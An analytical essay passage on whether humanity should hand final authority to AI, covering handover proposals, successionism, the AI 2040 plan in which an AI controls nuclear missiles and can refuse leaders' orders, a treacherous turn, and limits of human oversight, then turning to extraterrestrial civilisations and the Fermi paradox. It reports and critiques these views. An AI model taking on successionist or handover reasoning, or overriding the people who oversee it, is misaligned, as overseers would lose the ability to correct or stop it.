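Someone who lets a car steer or an AI agent write a program delegates a task, but still chooses the goal and can stop the machine. Delegating a decision goes further. A finance ministry might let an AI system set tax rates every month without anyone's approval, while parliament could still reverse a rate or end the arrangement. People give up the final say when nobody keeps the power to overrule the AI or end the arrangement. A country that put its nuclear missiles under an AI that could refuse the president's orders would have given up the final say over them, even if it did so by a lawful vote.

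People hand over control only when they give up the final say, but delegating a decision can lead to that. To take a decision back, they need legal authority, physical control of the machines, and enough skill to do the work themselves. A reader commenting on the online essay *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that institutions can remain intact on paper while losing this skill, and that advising an AI is not the same as doing the work. For example, after twenty years of letting an AI set tax rates, a finance ministry might employ nobody who had ever set one. Parliament could still vote to switch the AI off, but it would hesitate if months of chaos were likely to follow. The ministry could guard against this by running the tax system without AI for a few weeks each year, though it would lose some of the savings that made the AI attractive.

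### What people might hand over

Scott Alexander defends handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). He treats government as a service and argues that machines could provide it as they provide other services. He describes several versions of handover, and Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads him as favouring the fifth, which he calls "God". In this version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If the AI were wiser and kinder than its makers, detailed instructions might only make its choices worse.

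An essay published by the research organisation Forethought argues for handing control to AIs that reflect philosophically, on the grounds that they would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to make a terrible moral mistake on a large scale. One way to hand over control would be to give AIs basic political rights.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes a more limited arrangement, in which AIs pursue only minimal goals and use conservative means. They would put off rapid industrial growth and expansion into space until they understood human values better. They would learn about those values by interviewing actual people, even though simulating people or reasoning from brain scans might be more efficient.

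*AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, would give AI control over a few matters, such as nuclear weapons, and leave ordinary policy to people.

| Arrangement | What AI would decide | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| AI sets taxes under a parliament | Tax rates | The power to reverse them, while they have the skill to use it |
| Limited handover | How to reach a few minimal goals by cautious means | Their institutions, and perhaps the chance to take control back |
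| *AI 2040* | Whether to allow acts such as a nuclear launch | Day-to-day policy |
| Political rights for reflective AIs | Public questions, together with human voters | Their own votes, though AIs might come to outnumber them |
| Alexander's "God" | Everything | Whatever the AI left to them |

The comparison between government and other services supports the first row much better than the last. Unlike customers, who can usually dismiss a service provider, people who had asked a godlike AI to arrange the world could not dismiss it, so they would have to judge it correctly the first time. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent, and the possibility of a treacherous turn gives some support to her doubt.

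Handing over control may therefore require more confidence than delegating a decision. Suppose people are 95% sure that an AI would govern better than they do. If they are wrong but can take power back, they may suffer only a few bad years, whereas if they cannot take it back, they may lose everything they care about. A supporter of handover could answer that human government also risks disaster, such as nuclear war, and that waiting has drawbacks. This is a fair point, but it favours a handover only if people have good evidence that the AI's risk is smaller.

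### Consent and agency

Someone building AI at one of the large laboratories told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. She found this attitude common. She asks what democracy would mean under AI rule, and at what point most of humanity would consent to being ruled that way.

A worldwide referendum would answer only part of her objection, because people born afterwards would have had no vote. Every constitution also binds people who never agreed to it, but most democracies accept this partly because later generations can amend the document, whereas they could not reverse a handover.

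The Forethought essay replies that the world would disenfranchise far more beings without a handoff, because it might come to contain vast numbers of digital minds with no political rights. Even if those minds matter morally, this argument better supports giving them some votes than leaving people without effective ones.

Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to the idea of a perfectly aligned ruler. He argues that no complex intelligence is fully aligned even within itself, because each person, group or AI is a coalition of wills struggling for control, often productively. No settlement can satisfy every will, so a permanent peace creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. He concludes that no single power can deserve authority over everyone, and states for the record that he does not consent to such rule.

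Zhou also thinks a good future would let people perfect themselves, and he rejects one in which machines solve every problem and people become irrelevant. As present-day evidence, he cites the style of Anthropic's Claude, which he keeps finding in slides, emails and videos by people who used to have their own voices.

The argument about conflicting wills proves less than Zhou wants. A supreme court also has authority over people who will never agree, and few of them think this makes the court illegitimate. However, the losers in a court case can campaign to change the law or the judges, and a permanent handover would remove that possibility. The same objection would apply to a human dictator who was certain to rule forever.

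In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz agrees that most people do not want a handover, but he argues that critics of a handover have nothing better to offer. He says every alternative he has seen would either be worse or collapse, unless it involves not building superintelligence. One example is the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to use AI for monitoring and to keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become able to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

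Mowshowitz claims only that he knows of no stable alternative, so someone may still find one. But his criticism applies to any plan in which people supervise machines that keep getting faster. If human review takes a day and the machines need a decision within a second, the reviewers have to slow the machines, approve decisions they have not examined, or let other machines do the reviewing.

### People who would welcome successors

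Most supporters of a handover want humans to survive it. A smaller group, sometimes called successionists, would accept or even welcome AI replacing humans. Teslo doesn't think the view is popular, but she has heard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place.

Some successionists think the purpose of humans is to produce AI. In *The Silicon Man*, an essay that Teslo quotes, Ginevra Lily Davis describes humans as an intermediate step and says that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Davis also calls humans a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Elon Musk first became interested in AI as a way to oppose Google co-founder Larry Page's successionism, but he now uses the same comparison. According to Teslo, he has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a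 great success condition for a biological bootloader".

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a more personal reason to hand over control. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture but not its genes. Parents don't usually want to control their children forever, and many are glad when a child surpasses them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that humanity has no unified view that could govern what happens, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see these agents as their offspring and take pride in them.

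Evolution has no purposes, so humans' ability to build AI doesn't mean they are meant to. Moravec's comparison of machines to children would be more persuasive if the machines resembled children in the ways parents care about. A machine civilisation might have no experiences, or might devote itself to something no human would find worthwhile. Parents also rarely expect a child's success to require their own death. Sutton's argument is about what will happen, but an inevitable outcome isn't necessarily good. People could also make its first premise false by agreeing on what to build.

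### The dispute of November 2026

Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 25 November 2026, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should do so safely instead of fighting to keep control. She attributed this account to people familiar with internal discussions and did not report that the view was company policy. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that chief executive Dario Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

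The article also quoted rival executives. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amanda Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at another event in November.

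Mills drew partly on Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using rules derived from human values.

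Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed people should surrender free will to AI. According to Castro, he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared giving AI control with autocracy, which would not be justified even if it were more efficient. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes AI governing society, but distinguishes this from AI carrying out a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours many uses of AI for such tasks, but thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some, including AI that develops more powerful AI with too little supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

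An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length. Mowshowitz thinks that Amodei's reply matches his other public statements and that Axios framed them uncharitably. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

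Axios and Amodei can both be right, since some employees may hold a view their chief executive rejects. Many people may also expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, but people there did not always think it was good. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The figure is hard to interpret because the community has no clear boundary and people mean different things by "handover".

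Amodei's distinction works well for cars but badly for many decisions between driving and governing. An AI that decided which patients got a scarce treatment, or how much income each household received, would be both completing a task and exercising public power. Whether this counted as a handover would depend on who could overrule the AI. His rivals' statements also leave this question open, since all these companies sell systems that take over more decisions each year.

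Governments have made similar promises with little more detail. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. A person involved in a decision may also lack the time or information to change it.

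### A slowdown that ends in a handover

*AI 2040* is among the most detailed attempts to work out how people could keep control long enough to choose what happens next. In it, the AI Futures Project recommends a plan, told as a year-by-year story in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries act in their own interests. Without the plan, superintelligence in the story would arrive in 2030.

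The main step in Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China that does not depend on trust. Alexander (2026), who contributed some writing to the plan but is not a listed author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how it would work. Because few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, the two governments could jointly control new supply. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the huge electricity use of data centres, then move them to licensed sites that each side's inspectors could audit.

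According to the plan's estimates, this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The agreement would therefore provide limited time. The plan also calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses, so that neither side could resume the race with far more computing power than before.

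The timetable has four stages:

1. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate.
2. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, where other AIs and people watch what they do.
3. For several years, billions of copies work on alignment and other problems.
4. Around 2040, if everyone is very sure that the systems are fully aligned, governments hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer.

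After the fourth stage, an American president or Chinese leader would still make day-to-day policy decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Alexander reasons that by then the main remaining dangers, such as nuclear war or a broken agreement, would come from people. In the story, the AIs build superintelligence soon afterwards, though Alexander thinks they should wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

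A plan to keep AI under control would thus require people to give up the final say. An AI that can only refuse a launch has less power than one that can order an attack, and people might reasonably want such a safeguard. But whoever controls the missiles can also threaten to use them. If no one could overrule the AI, only its own values would limit it to guarding the missiles, and people would run the policy layer only with its permission.

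The order of events also affects how free the choice would be. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live well on a "citizen's dividend" funded by AI-driven growth. Voters would decide about the handover after losing the bargaining power that work gives them, and much of their advice would come from AIs. Experts begin to trust the systems in 2039, which would leave the public about a year to understand and accept a permanent change. Dropping the handover date could meet this objection, since the plan allows the pause to continue while alignment remains unsolved.

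### Whether the plan could work

Friedman's main objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that the AI 2040 story moves from early prototypes to inspections, near-total accounting for chips and worldwide enforcement in about three years. By the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist. Core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has either not begun or is not on track.

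Friedman adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and would bargain for security guarantees, exemptions and access to the technology in return for supporting the agreement. Some of them control parts of the chip supply chain, and any of them could delay the agreement because it depends on their factories and equipment.

Inspectors might also find an unexplained training run and disagree about what it was for, which more sensors would not resolve. Each government would have reasons to accept the explanation that suited it. Even when good verification exposes cheating, someone still has to be willing to act on the evidence.

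Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios (*First look*) that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience was unlikely to listen. That is a sensible reason to publish the plan, but anyone relying on the plan to keep humans in control would need better evidence that governments will adopt it in time.

Past agreements give limited encouragement. Alexander notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before breaking down, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. AI may be harder to limit because the computing needed to train a given system tends to fall each year, whereas missiles do not become easier to build in a university.

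Some people in AI safety prefer a plan that needs no treaty, which Alexander has called plan C. The companies that care most about safety would build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is functionally the same as an openly nationalist plan to dominate AI. In both, a group decides that it is good and must therefore build powerful AI first. Even if plan C prevented a takeover, a few companies would have made the choice for everyone else.

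### Choosing not to build it

In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people can prevent artificial general intelligence. He is most concerned about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A tool with one or two of these properties can be very useful and still leave a person in charge, but a system with all three could replace that person.

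Aguirre would require developers to account for the computing power they use, and he suggests caps of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability for harm, and safety rules would tighten as systems became more capable and autonomous. Companies could still build powerful tools for science and medicine.

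Aguirre's approach keeps the final say with people more directly than *AI 2040* does, because it includes no scheduled handover. It would also give up some benefits. If autonomous systems could cure a disease ten years sooner than tools could, people would die during the delay. Adopting the approach would mean accepting such losses to avoid the risk of an outcome that people could not undo.

A cap on computing would need regular revision. Suppose a government set it at a tenth of the amount needed for a dangerous system, and better methods halved that amount every year. The cap would be too high after about three years and four months. To keep lowering it, the government would have to restrict ever smaller data centres, and eventually machines that many businesses and universities own. Alexander expects that stopping this process entirely could require measures that looked authoritarian,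 so he wants to use the time an agreement provides to solve alignment, while Aguirre wants to close off the path to dangerous systems.

Although the two proposals end differently, both need a count of chips, inspections and an agreement among rival governments. A government that had these in place could decide later whether the limit should ever rise.

### Whether a choice can hold

All these proposals assume that people can make a collective choice and stick to it. Guive Assadi questions this in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which examines what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He cites the rise of agriculture as a major change that no one chose. Early farmers in many places seem to have been shorter and less healthy than foragers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming societies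 could outnumber and displace their neighbours.

AI could put similar pressure on anyone who insisted on human control. Suppose two countries start out equal. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other waits for human approval and grows by 5%. After fifteen years, the first economy is twice the size of the second. Citizens of the slower country might prefer their own government and still vote to copy their rival out of fear. The same pressure affects companies. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who writes that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to the machines because doing so has brought success.

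Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

A world government could forbid a handover and would have no rival to fear. It would also be the most dangerous institution to lose control of, because an AI or a small group that captured it would face no outside opposition. Zhou's objection to a single power with authority over everyone also applies here.

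Coordination avoids that concentration, but it has to last. Suppose ten developers promise not to build an AI that humans cannot overrule, and each has a 2% chance of breaking the promise in any year. The chance that all ten keep it for fifteen years is only about 5%. If two governments control all the developers instead, and each has the same 2% chance of breaking the promise, the chance that both keep it is about 55%. These figures assume that each party decides independently and that nobody reacts to a breach. Inspections could improve the odds by exposing a breach early, so that a government would expect to gain little from cheating. The American and Chinese statements about human control do not provide for inspections.

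An agreement might also have to limit how fast its members' economies grow. In Alexander's example, the American and Chinese economies start out equal, but America's grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%, which makes America's about nine times as large within ten years. China would have reason to leave the agreement long before the gap got that wide, even if America had kept every promise about AI. *AI 2040* therefore restricts the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

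A defensive advantage would let people refuse a handover without getting everyone else to agree. If an attacker needed to be three times as strong as a defender, the slower country in the earlier example would be safe for about twenty-four years, assuming strength is proportional to the size of the economy. It could extend that period by investing more in defence. The advantage would have to cover computer networks, biological weapons and propaganda as well as armies, because a rival's AI could shut down a country's power stations or persuade its voters without crossing its borders.

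A handover could itself create the first of Assadi's conditions. An AI with final authority over every government could stop countries from competing, which is much of the appeal of giving it the missiles in *AI 2040*. People would avoid a future that nobody chose, but the handover would be their last choice, and everything afterwards would depend on the AI's goals. To keep making choices, they would need rules that bind rival states and companies but that people can still amend.

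## Extraterrestrial civilisations as rivals

Human rules would not bind a civilisation that began around another star. Other agents that might displace humans as the dominant ones at first depend on people for something, such as electricity, labour or legal permission, which gives people time to shape or stop them. An alien civilisation would need nothing from humans and might be millions of years old by the time humans learned of it. It could compete with humans for Earth, or for distant galaxies that humanity's descendants might otherwise have used.

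### Why a single best guess misleads

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The Milky Way is roughly ten billion years old, and most estimates of the time a civilisation would need to settle it are around ten million years, a thousandth of that age. If even a few civilisations had set out early, one of them should have reached us by now.

The usual way to estimate how many civilisations we could detect in the galaxy is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed as a rough guide:

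detectable civilisations = stars formed per year × share with planets × habitable planets per system × share of those planets with life × share of those where life becomes intelligent × share of intelligent civilisations that become detectable × years they stay detectable

Astronomers know roughly how many stars form and how many have planets, but nobody knows how often life begins. Earth is the only known example, and we would not be here if life had failed to begin on it. Most people who use the Drake equation still enter a single best guess for each factor, and their published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations.

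In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) use an invented example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. The chance that a civilisation arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which gives a chance of one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

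But if every value from 0 to 0.2 is equally likely for each factor, 21% of simulated galaxies have no civilisations, because a few unusually low factors are enough to leave a galaxy empty. The average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy, but a minority of crowded galaxies raise it, and the median is only about nine.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then assigned ranges to the real factors as well. They assumed a civilisation might stay detectable for between 100 and 10 billion years. For the rate at which life begins, they used a distribution centred on once per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They chose such a wide range because so little is known about the chemistry. The volume of suitable material on a young planet, for example, could alone vary by 20 orders of magnitude.

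The average result is 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. Sandberg and colleagues count us as alone in the galaxy if the expected number is below one. They also calculated how various failures to find anyone should change the odds:

| Evidence included | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
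| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of other galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No permanent settlement in our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The jump in the last row depends on assuming that some civilisations would spread through the galaxy and that we would recognise the result. The figures in the first row depend mostly on the origin of life. With every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is still 41%, so a discovery that life begins easily would overturn much of the result. Sandberg and colleagues also randomly combined values that other researchers had published. This lowered the chance that we are alone to 30% for the galaxy and 10% for the observable universe.

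Sandberg and colleagues find that the silence is much better evidence that life rarely begins than that civilisations destroy themselves. It lowers their median estimate of how long civilisations last by a factor of about two at most. Some people do explain the silence by self-destruction, but almost every civilisation would have to destroy itself, since the galaxy could still fill up if 99% of them failed.

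### What searches have found

Searches had found no compelling evidence of alien technology by October 2025, according to *Solar Hegemony* (2025), a study of which stars could host observers like us. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) concludes that civilisations that openly use the energy of a whole galaxy are rare or absent. The main evidence is an infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies, which found none where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. The survey could have missed a civilisation that used 10% of its galaxy's starlight.

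The silence of nearby stars is weaker evidence. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that ordinary human transmissions would be detectable from about 59 light-years away, while the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. Even if a million civilisations like ours were scattered through it, most likely none would be close enough for us to detect.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* also questions whether expansion has to be visible, since machines might spread from star to star without noticeably changing a galaxy's light. The paper therefore recommends looking for alien artefacts and faint signs of technology. If this is right, an empty-looking sky is good evidence against conspicuous empires but does little to rule out a quiet machine nearby.

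### A model of expansive civilisations

An expansive civilisation spreads through space and visibly changes what it occupies. The literature calls such civilisations "grabby", a term from Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote *The Age of Em*, and three co-authors. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, describe them with three numbers: the speed *s* at which they expand, a timescale *k*, and a power *n*. The chance that one has begun in a given region by time *t* after the Big Bang is:

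(t / k)ⁿ

The chance of a new one falls to zero once another expansive civilisation has taken the region.

The power comes from a 1983 argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. Evolution may have to pass through several hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step is proportional to the time available, so the chance of completing *n* of them in sequence is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Cancer risk rises steeply with age for a similar reason, because cancer typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

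Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. On average, the steps and the time left over should divide a planet's habitable life into equal parts. Earth has about 1.1 billion of its 5.4 billion habitable years left, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests about twelve. After other corrections, they use a power of six as a middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

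By this rule, humans seem to have appeared early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times longer. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long as Earth has a million times Earth's chance of producing a civilisation, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues argue that we are early because expansive civilisations will eventually take nearly all the available space, after which a civilisation like ours can no longer arise.

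Hanson and colleagues estimate the timescale by assuming that our date is typical of when expansive civilisations begin. They estimate the speed from the fact that we see no such civilisations. Leaving aside the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started a billion light-years away and spread at 10% of the speed of light would be visible from Earth for nine billion years before it arrived. At 80%, it would be visible for only 250 million years. We should therefore see slow civilisations in our sky, whereas most of the fast ones we could see would already have arrived and prevented us from existing. Hanson and colleagues conclude that expansive civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light.

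With these estimates, expansive civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, though their light has not reached us. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand at the same speed, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If they stay home, a meeting would take at least twice as long.

The model also gives little reason to expect quiet civilisations nearby, meaning those that do not expand, do not last or do not visibly change their surroundings. On the middle estimate, they would have to outnumber expansive ones by more than 10,000 to one before we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy. If that ratio is right, our own chance of becoming expansive is below one in 10,000, so anyone who expects to find neighbours should be pessimistic about humanity's future in space.

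### Whether humans are really early

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, dispute the premise that evolution had to pass through improbable "hard steps". Carter inferred those steps from the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, although nothing seemed to connect the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. Mills and colleagues argue that conditions on Earth's surface could explain the timing. If the early Earth could not support complex cells, animals or people, each had to wait for the environment to change, and none was necessarily improbable.

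Steps are usually judged hard because they happened only once, but John Barrow and Frank Tipler warned in 1986 that a trait may look unique only because every other lineage that acquired it has died out. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they acknowledge that the most popular candidates, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, came at fairly even intervals, as the model predicts. If their alternative is right, humans may not be early, and the argument for a deadline loses its main support. Intelligent life might also be more common, which would make the lack of any sign of it harder to explain.

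Humans also look less early if long-lived stars rarely host advanced life. Most of these stars are small, dim red dwarfs, and *Solar Hegemony* argues that their planets are unlikely to have observers like us. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with six hard steps and no planet habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans could be as late as the eleventh percentile of all civilisations, which would be only mildly surprising. But they object that ruling out red dwarfs assumes advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Life might instead develop on ocean worlds, where many of the problems with red-dwarf planets would matter little.

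People who agree on the biology can still disagree about what our place in history implies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares two rules for reasoning about this. Suppose two possible universes seem equally likely at first, one with a single civilisation like ours and the other with a thousand of the same size. The self-indication assumption treats you as a random member of all the observers who might have existed, which makes the second universe a thousand times as likely as the first. Under the self-sampling assumption, the odds stay even because you are treated as a random member of only the observers who actually exist.

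Under the self-indication assumption, the report puts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe below 0.1%. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Hanson and colleagues use implicitly, it puts the chance between 64% and 92%, depending on its starting assumption about how common life is, so it does not reproduce their conclusion that we should expect neighbours. The self-sampling result reverses if planets around long-lived stars can definitely support advanced life. Because the results depend so much on an unsettled question in philosophy, Hanson and colleagues' dates for contact are better treated as one model's output than as a forecast.

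The self-indication assumption gives more weight to universes with many civilisations like ours, so it makes other civilisations more likely. But there is room for many only if few of them expand. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, show that the assumption therefore lowers any earlier estimate of our chance of surviving to expand, though a sky survey that found no other civilisations would partly reverse this. They think the effect is large enough for such surveys to test the assumption itself.

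Two other papers raise more general concerns about the model. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that an empty region in a mostly occupied universe is hard to reconcile with the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. But it adds that astronomers could in principle test the idea by studying distant galaxies. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) prefers a simpler model of cosmic expansion because critics can dismiss an entire theory over one doubtful assumption.

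### What contact would do to the human position

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman expect any civilisation we meet to be much stronger than ours. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, so a civilisation picked at random would probably have had advanced technology for far longer. One that could reach us would be ahead of us even if it were younger, because we cannot yet travel between stars. The outcome of contact would depend mainly on what the other civilisation wanted.

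Baum and colleagues sort possible contacts by whether they would benefit humanity, make little difference or cause harm, which is a separate question from whether humans would stay dominant. If astronomers only detected a distant civilisation, people might change their philosophy or religion, but they would still run the Earth. A conversation with a planet 50 light-years away would also leave them in charge, since each reply would take a century. A friendly civilisation that came here to cure diseases and prevent wars would end human dominance if humans could not overrule it, however much it improved their lives.

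The zoo hypothesis, one explanation for why we have not detected alien civilisations, holds that aliens know about Earth but hide from us, treating the planet as a kind of wildlife reserve. If so, humans have already lost their dominance or never had it, and control Earth only by permission, like gorillas in a protected park. No evidence supports the hypothesis, and it is hard to test because the aliens would be trying not to leave any.

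An extraterrestrial civilisation could harm humans without hating them. A selfish civilisation might want Earth's resources, though Baum and colleagues think a society capable of interstellar travel would probably have found ways to meet its need for food and labour. An impartial civilisation might be no safer. If it wanted as much life or happiness as possible, and could produce more of it with Earth's resources than humans do, it would have a reason to replace them. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same problem in their argument about digital minds. An impartial civilisation might also attack a fast-growing species early to protect others. Visitors could also do great damage by accident, by bringing a disease, a computer virus or a badly designed AI.

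Baum and colleagues warn that a long list of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely. They also argue that rapid growth may be unsustainable on a galactic scale, in which case most surviving civilisations would have learned to live within limits and would have less need of Earth. But a civilisation could expand at the fastest sustainable rate and still consume whatever it reached.

### Alien machines

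The economist Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an artificial intelligence, citing the astronomers Martin Rees and Seth Shostak, among others. Part of the view's appeal comes from comparing how long each stage of a civilisation might last. If a species took 300 years to get from radio to machines that replaced it, and the machines lasted three million years, a visitor arriving at a random moment would be 10,000 times as likely to find the machines. This reasoning depends on the assumptions that the machines last and that most species build them. Naudé supports the second assumption by supposing that Earth is typical, but Earth has not yet produced a civilisation of machines.

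He gives two reasons to fear them. The first is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one might suddenly develop superior technology. Each therefore has a reason to hide, and to destroy any other it finds.

Naudé presents this as a game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and an alien civilisation that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys Earth and benefits the attacker by removing a possible future threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. Striking is then the aliens' best move, so Earth should stay silent.

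These payoffs guarantee the result, because they give friendly contact no value and striking no downside. Suppose instead that removing a possible threat is worth 1 to the aliens, but a strike has a 10% chance of revealing them to a third civilisation, in which case they would lose 50. They would then lose 4 on average by attacking. Naudé himself notes that an attacker would have to worry about revealing its position. The hypothesis is still useful as a warning, because civilisations many light-years apart would find it very hard to negotiate, inspect one another's weapons or build trust through trade.

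His second reason for concern is that civilisations may have to expand. A planet's resources are limited, and natural selection may favour civilisations that take more. Even a peaceful civilisation might colonise its neighbourhood to stop a dangerous rival from doing so. This resembles competitive exclusion on the scale of a galaxy. A species confined to one planet would be badly placed to compete.

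Naudé acknowledges that both arguments may project human habits onto machines that evolution did not shape. Other researchers have suggested that artificial superintelligences might prefer to cooperate with or avoid one another. A civilisation with good enough telescopes and factories might also have no reason to travel, because it could study other worlds from a distance and make whatever it wanted at home.

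He also considers whether artificial superintelligence could explain the silence by destroying every civilisation that builds it. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI that destroyed its makers could expand in their place, so we might see its effects instead of theirs. AI would explain the silence only if the machines also died out, did not expand or spread too quietly for us to notice.

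Naudé concludes that people may be wise to develop AI faster, so that they can detect alien civilisations and defend themselves. This is poor advice if the main danger is an expansive civilisation hundreds of millions of years away. The Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that a human civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would lose only about 0.0000019% of the volume it could reach by starting a century later. A hostile machine nearby would be a more urgent threat, but if it were a million years ahead of us, a few years of faster AI development would probably make little difference. Hurrying would also increase the danger from AI made on Earth, which could arrive within decades.

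### Whether to send signals

Some astronomers want to send messages into space as well as listen for them. Stephen Hawking and the Nobel Prize-winning astronomer Martin Ryle both warned against this, and Ryle feared an attack. The geographer Jared Diamond called astronomers preparing to send such signals "naïve, even dangerous", because humans have so often killed, enslaved or displaced the unfamiliar peoples and apes they encountered. The writer David Brin asked whether advanced aliens might be keeping quiet because they know something we don't.

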